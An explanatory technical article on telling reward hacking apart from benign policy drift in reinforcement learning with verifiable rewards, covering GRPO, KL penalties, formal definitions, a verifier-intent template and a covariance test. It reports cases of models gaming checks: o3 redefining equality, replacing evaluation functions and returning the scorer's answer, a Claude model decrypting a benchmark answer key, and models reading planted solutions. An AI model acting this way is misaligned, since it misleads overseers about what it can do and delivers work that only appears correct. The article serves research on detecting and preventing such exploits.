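# Telling reward hacking apart from benign policy drift in reasoning RL

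## Training on checked answers and the changes it brings

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each problem several times, a program accepts or rejects each attempt, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checking, traces the name to Tülu 3, a published training recipe. The method spread after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and most openly released reasoning models now depend on it.

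Training a model this way usually changes more than its accuracy. Its solutions may grow several times longer, shrink to a few lines, switch languages halfway through, or use methods found in no textbook. Such a change can be a better way of solving problems, a harmless by-product of training, or reward hacking, where the model earns reward through a gap between what the checking program tests and what its builder wanted to detect. Telling these apart starts with how a single training step works.

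### One problem, four attempts

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, illustrates its data preparation with this problem: the real numbers x and y satisfy x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0; find the smallest possible x. Completing the square gives (x − 11)² + (y − 8)² = 72, a circle of radius 6√2 around (11, 8), so the smallest x is 11 − 6√2. Because programs make mistakes in parsing such expressions, Yu and colleagues had a language model rewrite their problems so that every answer is an integer. The new prompt gives the form of the answer as k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, so the answer key holds 19.

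Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and therefore to every possible response. Researchers call this distribution over responses the policy. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training. In a reasoning model, most of the rollout is chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before its final answer.

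Suppose the policy produces four rollouts for this prompt. The first completes the square, reaches 11 − 6√2 and answers 19. The second simplifies √72 incorrectly, gets 11 − 2√6, and answers 11 + 2 + 6, which is also 19. The third minimises y instead of x and answers 16. The fourth omits the square root and answers 11 − 72, or −61.

The next component is the verifier, which accepts or rejects a response and so sets its reward. It can be a test suite for code or a second language model acting as a judge. Here it is an answer key and a few lines of code that compare the final integer with 19. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. If the builder wanted correct solutions of the original problem, the second rollout is an accepted error, meaning that it passes without having the property the verifier was meant to detect. Such an error is plausible. The answer that Yu and colleagues print for the original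 problem, 11 − 2√6, is wrong but yields the same key as the right answer.

RLVR normally checks only the final answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as the method's characteristic gap, because a sound derivation and a fabricated one earn the same reward if they reach the same answer. Checking the steps does not necessarily close this gap. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a controlled study with an artificial rewriting task, the verifier checks that each step starts where the last one ended and that the final state is the target, but not that each rewrite obeys the grammar.

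### From reward to update

The training algorithm now has to turn four rewards into a change in the model. The usual choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average of the group instead, and scores each rollout by its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

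Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards across the prompt's G rollouts. In the example, the mean is 0.5 and every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation (dividing by G) is also 0.5, and the four advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. DAPO's verifier gives a rejected answer −1 rather than 0, but the advantages are the same because the formula removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards.

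Dividing by the standard deviation matters more when successes are scarce. If only one of the four rollouts had passed, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the success would get an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If a fraction p of the group passes, each success gets √((1 − p)/p). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, sampled 16 rollouts per question, so a single success among them would get about +3.9. A rare success gets the same advantage whether it came from an insight or a trick. If all rollouts pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object that dividing by the standard deviation overweights questions that are nearly always or nearly never solved, and their variant omits the division.

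The update then raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with positive advantage and lowers it for the others. A clipping rule keeps each change small. At the common setting, the update stops raising the probability of a token that started at 0.01 once it passes 0.012. When the reward comes only at the end, every token in a rollout has the same advantage. The false simplification in the second rollout therefore gets the same +1 as the correct algebra before it, and so would a stray remark or a phrase in Chinese. Over thousands of problems, features that appear equally often in accepted and rejected rollouts should roughly cancel out, while features that are more common in accepted rollouts are reinforced, whether or not they caused the acceptance.

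Training on some problems also changes the answers to others, because one policy answers all of them. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked questions that their model already solved every time at the start of training. All answers in the group for such a question have zero advantage, so these questions give no training signal toward longer answers, but their answers still lengthened. Wu, Chen and colleagues' explanation is that words such as "wait" and "however", which open a new stretch of reasoning and help on hard problems, became more common everywhere.

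The reward also does not tie the chain of thought to ordinary prose. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce written examples, does this by penalizing departures from the examples at every token. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) contrasts this with RLVR, which scores the outcome and puts no direct pressure on the chain of thought, so even the meanings of words in it can change.

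### The penalty that held the policy in place

For some years a second term in the objective did resist such movement. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method behind chat assistants, takes its reward from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. It usually maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

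where x is the prompt, y the response, π_θ the policy in training and π_ref a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two distributions have parted: it is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes them than the reference does. The coefficient β sets the price of that distance.

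The KL penalty protected the reward model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model learns from the reference policy's responses and is reliable only on similar ones. It may give high scores to very bad responses that differ greatly from those it learned from. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) reports that a large policy quickly finds shortcuts in the reward model, so the policy's measured performance rises while its true performance falls. The paper describes the KL penalty as the most common remedy.

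The penalty depends only on how far the trained policy has moved from the reference model, not on what changed. Suppose the reference model opens one solution in ten with a certain phrase and the trained policy opens nine in ten with it. That shift adds about 1.76 nats to the divergence, whether the phrase begins a useful check of the working or fools a judge model.

Work on reasoning models has weakened the KL penalty and sometimes removed it. *DeepSeekMath*, which still trained against a reward model, set β at 0.04. A year later Guo and colleagues set it at 0.001 and also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, because the policy moves far from its starting point over thousands of steps. Yu and colleagues then dropped the penalty from DAPO. They argued that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without straying far from the original, whereas a model learning long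 chains of thought can diverge a great deal anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. *Magistral* (2025) reports that the policy "diverges substantially regardless" under GRPO and that keeping a reference copy does not justify the compute it uses. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because the policy and the reference would not fit together in the memory of two processors.

Liu and colleagues offer the only argument here that bears on safety. They argue that a rule-based verifier has no training data for the policy to stray from, so how far the policy moves is no longer a concern. They are right that such a verifier does not become less accurate as the policy moves, but any gaps it has are there from the start, and a policy that moves freely may reach them. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit which found that one mathematics checker accepts answers off by one whenever the correct value is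 10,000 or more.

Removing the KL penalty is common but not a settled rule. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. *FABSVer* (2026) describes a run in which a fixed reference model seemed to limit late reward gains until the researchers reset it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also sets β to zero, having found no benefit from the penalty, even though its reward comes from a judge model and the usual concern about learned rewards fully applies. In contrast, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a KL term in experiments with sparse rewards. However, those models were trained from scratch, and the penalty measured distance from the policy that had just produced the rollouts, so it stabilized the updates but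 did not keep the policy close to a starting model.

A large distance from the starting model is now the expected result of a reasoning run, so it is not in itself a warning sign. A run without a reference model doesn't record this distance unless someone computes it separately, and a run that keeps replacing its reference model records only the distance since the last replacement.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, describes a failure called reference drift, in which reward rises and the divergence climbs without limit while a held-out score falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends keeping β at 0.001 or above, which may be sensible for a run that shows this pattern. The falling score identifies the failure, since reward and divergence also rise in healthy runs. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) made the same distinction for RLHF,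 treating distance as a concern if the policy is hacking the reward, but not if the evaluation is robust.

A small distance from the original policy doesn't rule out reward hacking either. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), researchers trained a model to play a teacher, rewarded it based on the sentiment of the conversation, and kept its total divergence within a fixed limit. The model came to favour empty replies.

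### Four changes to judge

The most familiar change is longer reasoning. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, by reinforcement learning alone, with no written solutions to imitate. Its responses lengthened steadily until it used hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. Over the run, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

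Answers can also become shorter, usually because a designer has trained for brevity. Wu and colleagues cut off unusually long rollouts, but only on problems where every rollout in the group was correct. A small model's average length fell from 15,498 to 3,342 tokens per AIME problem, and its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 43.1%. However, *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning methods for shortening reasoning often lower accuracy.

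DeepSeek-R1-Zero also switched languages, sometimes mixing English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. These were the two main languages in its base model's training data, and nothing in R1-Zero's reward favoured keeping to one.

Unconventional solutions are the loosest category. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark that asks models to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but its verifier checks only the predicted labels. Models trained with RLVR listed the labels case by case without stating a rule, one of them on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

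### Two expensive mistakes

Someone who sees one of these changes in a training run can mistake a useful strategy for a fault and suppress it. When DAPO was being developed, the default practice was to penalise any response that hit the length limit, which punished sound reasoning for being long. When Yu and colleagues instead excluded those truncated responses from the update, their AIME score rose from 30 to 36. They also saw the policy begin to check and revise its own steps, which it had hardly ever done early in training. An observer who treated every departure from the starting model as a fault would have trained out this behaviour, and would probably never have noticed the loss, because the run would just have ended with a weaker model.

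The opposite mistake is to report an exploit as a new skill. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares the training reward with the verdicts of a separate model, GPT-4o, on 1,000 sampled questions at each checkpoint. One of the verifiers was a small language model fine-tuned for the job, which had done well on a fixed test set. After about 450 iterations, its rewards diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts, and most of the responses that fooled it were single symbols or gibberish. Accuracy fell and training eventually collapsed, which would have exposed the mistake, but other exploits can go unnoticed. In a study of leaky unit tests that Gupta and Joshi summarise, the training reward rose by 8.37 while held-out accuracy barely changed, and training did not collapse.

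## What separates an exploit from a legitimate strategy

Researchers training a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) place this solution on the same spectrum as Move 37, which astonished Go experts when DeepMind's AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016. They consider the flipped block undesirable and Move 37 desirable, but say they have no objective way to distinguish between such solutions.

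Neither surprise nor expert disapproval distinguishes an exploit from a legitimate strategy. Go players learn to play a shoulder hit on the third or fourth line, but AlphaGo played one on the fifth. In an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalls that players suspected that the operator had made a mistake. The training process doesn't distinguish them either, because the same optimisation produces both breakthroughs and exploits, as Dharna and colleagues point out.

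*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues that AlphaGo's Move 37 was good because the reward in Go perfectly specifies what the designers want, which is to win. When a reward may contain errors, a strategy that nobody understands could be a discovery or a bad strategy that the reward overrates, and people cannot always tell which. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) had already argued that telling Move 37 from the exploitation of a simulator bug requires understanding the user's intentions.

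The verifiers in RLVR fall between these cases. An answer key is a much better test of a correct maths solution than a block's height is of a finished stack, but it is less exact than the rules of Go are for deciding who won. In the circle problem, a wrong simplification still produced the right integer.

### Five standards and one copied answer

The circle problem asked for the smallest x, and its answer key was 19. Suppose a data preparation error leaves "ref: 19" at the end of the prompt, and the policy copies the number instead of completing the square. The answer is correct and the verifier accepts it. Researchers use at least five standards to decide whether a response like this is an exploit, and they give different results for this one.

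The most permissive standard treats the verifier as the specification, so any answer that passes is legitimate, whether the model derived it or copied it. Krakovna and colleagues give the best reason for this standard. A developer of a reinforcement learning algorithm wants to know whether it can maximise a given objective, and an agent that finds a loophole is evidence that it can. Anyone can also apply the standard without guessing what the designer intended.

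If any strategy the verifier rewards counts as legitimate, the verifier can never be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues had a model write test cases for a programming problem and then write code to satisfy them. Trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write valid tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Its reward was high, but it scored low on held-out, high-quality tests. Anyone who wanted working programs would call that run a failure. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) includes a coding task in which one unit test expects an incorrect output, so a correct program fails and the permissive standard favours a wrong one.

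Theorists have mostly asked whether the true objective suffers. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this idea its first formal definition. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two functions. A switch from π to π′ then raises one reward and lowers the other. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no switch can raise the measured reward and lower the true one. If the designer rewards only the attic, a robot that stops cleaning the bedroom and kitchen and cleans the attic instead raises its measured reward from 0 to 1, while the true value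 of its work falls from 2 to 1.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves a discouraging theorem about sets of policies that contain an open set, which roughly means that a policy can shift a little in every direction. On such a set, two reward functions that each distinguish between at least some policies are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically. The reason is easiest to see with policies that toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst. Suppose some other policy is worth as much as a coin that picks the best policy 40% of the time by the measured reward, and 60% of the time by the true reward. Switching from that policy to a 50% coin raises the measured reward and lowers the true one, so the pair is hackable. This conflict disappears only if the two percentages match for every policy, and then the rankings match too.

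For any finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, provided that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition as a correction.

Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, a verifier is hackable if it accepts even one wrong answer. Suppose one policy always gives that wrong answer, while another gives the right answer half the time and a wrong answer that the verifier rejects the other half. The verifier scores the first policy 1 and the second 0.5, but the first is never correct and the second is correct half the time. Almost every verifier in use is therefore hackable, which is useful to know before a training run but doesn't help anyone judge a change during one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress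 that a hackable reward is far from a guarantee of hacking.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, repair the definition by comparing everything with a base policy, which in RLVR would naturally be the model before training. They require that the measured reward correlate with the true one on the base policy's behaviour. This rules out absurd cases, such as rewarding the exact opposite of what one wants. Hacking then means that optimising the measured reward leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the condition in one line:

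$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here r is the true reward, r̃ the measured one, π*_r̃ the policy that maximises the measured reward, and π_ref the base policy.

The threshold is useful for judging whether a run has done damage overall, but it can miss exploits. Suppose a model passes 30 of 100 problems before training, all with correct answers. After training it passes 70, 40 with correct answers and 30 with wrong answers that the grader accepts. True performance has risen from 30 to 40, so the trained policy stays above the threshold, even though three quarters of the new reward came from wrong answers.

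If the true objective is a correct final answer, the copied 19 is legitimate. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) defines the true reward as also requiring complete and sound reasoning, and the copy fails that requirement. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on which true objective someone writes into it, and choosing that objective amounts to specifying the designer's intent.

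A stricter standard requires the method to be sound as well as the answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined the output of a small model trained on final answers alone. They found six ways in which it reached correct answers by unsound reasoning:

| Fault in the reasoning | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked preconditions | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
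| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2, 3 and declaring a rule for all n | 21 |
| "Miracle Steps" | Jumping from confused working to the right result | 21 |
| Unproved assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Errors that cannot affect the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

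The best argument for requiring sound reasoning is that unsound methods fail on other problems. Cancelling the twos in 12/24, for example, gives 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2. Rewarding soundness also seems to improve results. Mang and colleagues trained a model with a reward that grades the whole solution against a rubric for each problem. Given 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 62.6% of AIME 2024 problems with valid reasoning, compared with 26.7% for a model rewarded only for correct answers.

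A bare copied 19 fails the soundness standard because it has no derivation. But a policy could copy the number and write a valid derivation around it, and a grader of the written solution would pass it. The standard also depends on the grader's competence. Mang and colleagues discarded four problems because their annotators found the solutions too hard to judge or were unsure about them, and a panel of Go experts would probably have marked Move 37 as an error when AlphaGo played it. The slip over |x| also fails the standard, though it isn't hacking.

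In ordinary speech, people are cheating only if they know what they are doing. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) makes the strongest case for applying that standard to language models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. The model's code searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. When METR asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all 10 times. Older agents could not have known this about their own behaviour; one that drove a boat in circles to collect points, for example, had no concept of a race.

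*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) reports two more signs of deliberate exploitation. Some models acknowledged the rules of a game in their reasoning before breaking them, and a model that had used a hack once almost always used it again. This evidence is important for predicting how a model will behave elsewhere.

Whether the model knows it is violating the user's intentions is a much less useful test for sorting the changes in a training run. METR found that on some tasks o3 reliably considered its hacks to be in line with the user's intentions. In the case of the copied 19, two identical rollouts could be classified differently depending on whether the model took "ref: 19" for an accident or for part of the question. Roth and colleagues concede that they cannot always determine intent, since a model may open a file out of curiosity. The training update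 does not depend on what the model knew or intended. The Lego arm knew nothing, so this test would not count its behavior as an exploit, even though its designers still needed a better reward.

The remaining criterion is the designer's intent. Farquhar and colleagues define reward hacking as getting high reward in a way the designer "would not want if they understood". Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as reward hacking if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies hacking in RLVR, likewise defines it as a failure to fulfil the designer's true intent. Under these definitions, copying the 19 is an exploit in a run meant to teach mathematics, but it is the intended skill in a run meant to teach a model to find facts in a document.

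The same action can be an exploit or a legitimate strategy, depending on the designer's purpose. One prompt in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) states that the model's only goal is to pass the grading script and that the task description is merely a guide. Another describes reward hacks as undesirable and instructs the model to solve problems normally. A program that special-cases the grading script satisfies the first prompt but violates the second.

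Intent is the best of the five standards for judging a training run, because the others either depend on it or give answers that nobody running the training could use. Intent usually exists only in someone's head, but writing it down fixes this weakness.

### Writing the intent down before training

A verifier-intent statement is a short document the designer completes before the run. It records the property the designer wants, the test the verifier runs, the known gaps between the two, and which features of the method matter.

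Roth and colleagues offer a precedent for part of this. They added a small file system to a collection of text games and planted opportunities to cheat in it. They had defined every hack before any model played, so they didn't have to decide afterwards what counted as one. In a word-guessing game, for instance, they hid the target word in a file and flagged any attempt to read it, because the model was supposed to compute the answer rather than retrieve it. Across 12 models, the share of three-game runs in which the model read a hidden solution ranged from 0 to 56.3%.

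This worked because the researchers had planted the gaps themselves. They note that their approach assumes a clean environment and is poorly suited to complex ones that already have bugs. Real verifiers have gaps that nobody planted, so a list of forbidden tricks is not enough. The statement must also include the general property, to settle cases the list misses.

Here are two examples, one for the answer checker in the circle problem and one for a suite that tests programs:

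| Entry | Maths answer checker | Unit-test suite |
|---|---|---|
| Property wanted | The policy works out the correct answer to the original problem from the problem statement. | The program gives a valid output, within the time limit, for every input that the problem statement allows. |
| Test run | Code extracts the final integer and compares it with the key. | The suite runs the program on 20 inputs and compares each output with a stored one. |
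| Known gaps | Some wrong solutions yield the right integer. Some keys may be wrong. A prompt may contain its own key. The policy may remember answers from earlier training. | Most inputs go untested. Some problems have several valid outputs but only one stored. Some stored outputs contradict the problem. The program may be able to reach the tests and the scorer. |
| Features of the method that matter | The answer must not come from a copy of the key or from a step that works only by coincidence. Reviewers must be able to follow the reasoning in English. | The program must compute its output from its input. It must not look up stored outputs or alter the tests, the scorer or the clock. |
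| Features left free | Order of steps, notation, choice of theorem, and length up to 16,000 tokens | Algorithm, data structures and style |

The property in the maths statement refers to the original problem, not to the integer that stands in for it, so a wrong simplification that yields 19 is an accepted error. The known gaps should also include faults in the checking code, such as accepting answers that are off by one.

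Remembering a theorem is part of doing mathematics, but remembering the answer to a particular problem is no more a solution than "ref: 19" is. Mang and colleagues made their model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems on which the model had produced Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of those on which its reasoning had other faults. This suggests that the model often remembered the answer when it produced Miracle Steps. A designer can tell whether a model remembered a theorem or an answer by changing the numbers in the problem.

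Exploitation is a change in the policy in which flawed responses that pass become more common because they earn reward. An accepted error is not necessarily exploitation, since any policy will sometimes make a mistake that happens to pass, as the starting model did before training. With this distinction, the statement can require sound steps without counting every sign error as a hack.

The gaps in the unit-test column come from cases researchers have encountered. Suppose a problem asks for any two numbers in the list 1, 4, 6, 9 that add up to 10. The program can return either 1 and 9 or 4 and 6, but a test suite that stores only the first pair rejects a correct program that finds the second. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, contains 154 hard problems and identifies nine whose tests either accept only one of several valid outputs or contradict the problem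 statement. In some of these, the expected output is arbitrary, so a model can hardly pass without hard-coding outputs or modifying the tests. Models hacked much more often on such problems. A designer who finds them while writing the statement should repair or remove them, since an honest policy earns no reward on them.

METR's examples show why the ban on touching the scorer is needed. In one, o3 redefined the equality operator so that every comparison with its output came out true. In another, it replaced the evaluation function with one that always reported success. In a third, its routine returned the scorer's own answer and switched off a step needed to measure its running time, so it appeared almost infinitely fast. A single rule requiring the program to compute its output from the input excludes all three.

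The last row of the table, which lists the features left free, protects legitimate strategies. Without it, a reviewer who sees a strange algorithm may decide on the spot that it was never intended. If AlphaGo's designers had written such a statement, the property would have been winning under the rules of Go, and the features left free would have included the line on which to play a shoulder hit.

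### The decision table

Once the designer has a statement of what they need, four questions are enough to classify a change. Does it earn reward? If so, does it earn it through the intended property? Does held-out correctness, measured with checks or problems not used in the reward, stay as high as before? And does the change worsen anything else the statement lists as needed, such as readable reasoning?

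| Earns reward? | Through the intended property? | Held-out correctness holds? | Anything else needed lost? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Exploitation |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Legitimate strategy |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Harmful drift |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes or no | Harmful drift |
| No | – | Yes | No | Benign drift |
| No | – | Yes | Yes | Harmful drift |
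| No | – | No | Yes or no | Harmful drift |

Flipping the Lego block earned reward without producing a stack, so it falls in the top row. Move 37 helped win the game without any loss to the designers, so it belongs in the row below. Copying the answer 19 is exploitation under the maths statement, even though the answer is correct, because the policy did not work it out from the problem.

A policy can exploit the reward without a fall in held-out correctness. It may learn to copy leaked answer keys while keeping or even improving its skill on problems without leaks. The top row therefore applies regardless of the answers to the last two questions. A fall is still a good reason to recheck whether the reward came through the intended property, since one common cause is the grader accepting wrong answers.

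A change in policy can earn reward for correct answers and still count as harmful drift. Suppose a policy solves more problems by reasoning in a mixture of languages that reviewers cannot follow, but the designer needs readable reasoning. The verifier correctly accepts the answers, but the reward has no term for readability. Adding one might help, whereas closing gaps in the answer checker would not. If the designer's stated requirements leave the choice of language open, the same change is a legitimate strategy.

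Many real changes combine legitimate strategies with exploits. Suppose shorter answers bring ten more acceptances per hundred, six from more efficient algebra and four from copied answer keys. A single label would hide one of these sources, so it is better to call the algebra a legitimate strategy and the copying an exploit. This requires separating correct responses from incorrect ones that were accepted.

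"Earns reward" means the change causes more answers to be accepted, not just that it appears while reward is rising. For example, the word "wait" may spread to problems the policy already solves every time, where it can't earn any more reward. The same change can therefore fall in different rows on different problems.

### The objection that intent is vague

METR admits that what counts as reward hacking can be "surprisingly ambiguous". In many runs of one programming task, the model wrote code to read answers that it wrongly assumed were available. METR counted this as hacking because training might have instilled the habit, but noted that it is unclear whether the attempt was really cheating. By the decision table, it is drift rather than exploitation because it gets no reward. It is still worth recording, since the habit would become exploitation as soon as a training prompt contained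 an answer.

A more serious worry is that designers will decide what they intended after seeing the result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a benchmark task in which the model plays an airline's service agent. The airline does not allow changes to basic economy flights, and the expected response was a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 found that the rules let any customer change cabin and let customers in a higher cabin change flights, so it proposed upgrading the cabin and then changing the flights. The benchmark scored this as a failure. Anthropic called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", but added that in other contexts clever paths around intended constraints could count as reward hacking.

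Both readings of the airline's policy are defensible, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the generous one. The dispute arose because nobody had settled the point beforehand. The benchmark's makers could have settled it in one sentence, by writing either that customers may pay for an upgrade in order to change flights or that no sequence of steps may move a basic economy booking to another flight.

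The absence of a rule only partly settles whether a strategy is legitimate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports on the model's run of BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 hard web searches. In two of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the encrypted answer key and decrypted it. It checked one answer with an ordinary search and submitted the other directly. Anthropic did not classify this as a security problem, because it had placed no restrictions on the search.

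That fairly answers whether the model disobeyed, but it doesn't make a decrypted answer evidence of search skill, which the benchmark is meant to measure. Anthropic evidently saw the difference. According to the model's system card, it re-ran 11 problems with the leaks removed, and eight remained correct. A verifier-intent statement separates the two questions because it describes the desired property, whether or not anyone thought to forbid a particular route.

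The objection to relying on the designer's intent is strong when that intent is only remembered. It is weaker when the designer has written a dated statement of intent, especially if they test the wording before training. To test it, two people can independently classify 50 accepted responses from the starting model as exploits or legitimate strategies, using only the statement. Where they disagree, the wording is too vague, and the designer can still fix it without knowing which interpretation would make the run look better.

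The statement will still be somewhat vague, and an unforeseen change may not clearly fall under either the property or the features left free. The designer should then record the change as undecided and amend the statement for the next run. Applying the amendment to the current run would be open to the same objection.

Dropping intent from the definition also wouldn't remove the need for judgement. Someone who uses a true reward function has to choose what it measures, and someone who requires sound reasoning has to decide which faults count. A designer may even openly adopt the permissive standard by writing that the desired property is acceptance by the verifier. Every rewarded change then does what the designer intended, but the designer can no longer cite rising reward as evidence that the model has improved at mathematics.

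## Checking whether the reward caused the change

A trait can become more common during training without earning any reward, so the first step in judging a change is to find out why the trait spread. It may make the verifier more likely to accept a response, which is what "earns reward" means in the decision table. The training algorithm may favour it regardless of the rewards, perhaps because it was already common. Or it may appear alongside something else that earns reward. For example, the policy may use a stock phrase mostly in solutions that are right for other reasons.

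### The covariance test

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that training on a prompt is a simpler problem than it appears, because the reward covers a whole response. The policy picks one complete response from a very large set of possible responses and receives a reward for it. In this setting, a short calculation gives how fast a trait should spread.

Let h(y) be 1 if response y has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let A(y) be the response's advantage. A natural policy gradient measures the size of an update by how far the probabilities move, not by how far the network's weights move. One step changes the probabilities like this:

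$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\eta A(y)}}{Z}$$

Here η is the step size, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For a small step, the new probability is roughly the old one times 1 + η(A(y) − E[A]), where E[A] is the average advantage. Adding this up over the responses with the trait gives the growth of P(h), the probability that a response has it:

$$\frac{dP(h)}{d\eta} = \mathbb{E}[hA] - \mathbb{E}[h]\,\mathbb{E}[A] = \operatorname{Cov}(h, A)$$

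Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for a prompt. Three of the four with Python code are correct, as is one of the four without. Half the group passes, so the advantage A is +1 for a correct rollout and −1 for a wrong one. Because the advantages average zero, the covariance of h and A is the average of h times A, where h is 1 for a rollout with code and 0 otherwise. The rollouts with code contribute 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 and the others contribute 0, so the average is 2/8 = 0.25. A step of size 0.1 should therefore raise the share of responses with code from 50% to about 52.5%.

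A single group is weak evidence, because even if code had no bearing on correctness, at least three of the four correct answers would use code 24% of the time. When the covariance is averaged over 100 such groups, chance would rarely move it more than 0.04 from zero.

The comparison also has to stay within each prompt's group, because GRPO only compares rollouts for the same prompt and pooled figures can misrepresent what it rewards. For example, on an easy problem, 12 of 16 rollouts might use code, with three quarters correct whether or not they use it. On a hard problem, 4 of 16 might use code, with a quarter correct either way. The covariance is zero on both problems. Pooling the two groups gives 10 correct out of 16 with code and only 6 out of 16 without it, so code looks like the better method only because it is more common on the easy problem. The same calculation works for any trait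 that a program can detect, including a switch of language partway through a rollout.

### Why the formula is inexact

Most training uses ordinary gradients, which favour responses that are already common. Suppose 40% of responses use one correct method, 10% use another equally correct method, and the rest are wrong. A natural gradient step raises the share of both correct methods at the same relative rate. In a simple policy with one adjustable score per response, an ordinary gradient also scales each response's update by its probability, so the common method grows 2.7 times as fast as the rare one in relative terms. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) analyses this effect and concludes that it biases training toward the likeliest correct solution. One method can therefore replace an equally correct one without earning more reward per use.

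A larger problem is that the derivation lets each response's probability move on its own, whereas a neural network computes all of them from the same parameters. Nguyen and colleagues write the effect of training on response y to problem x as

$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, K\, A(x, y)$$

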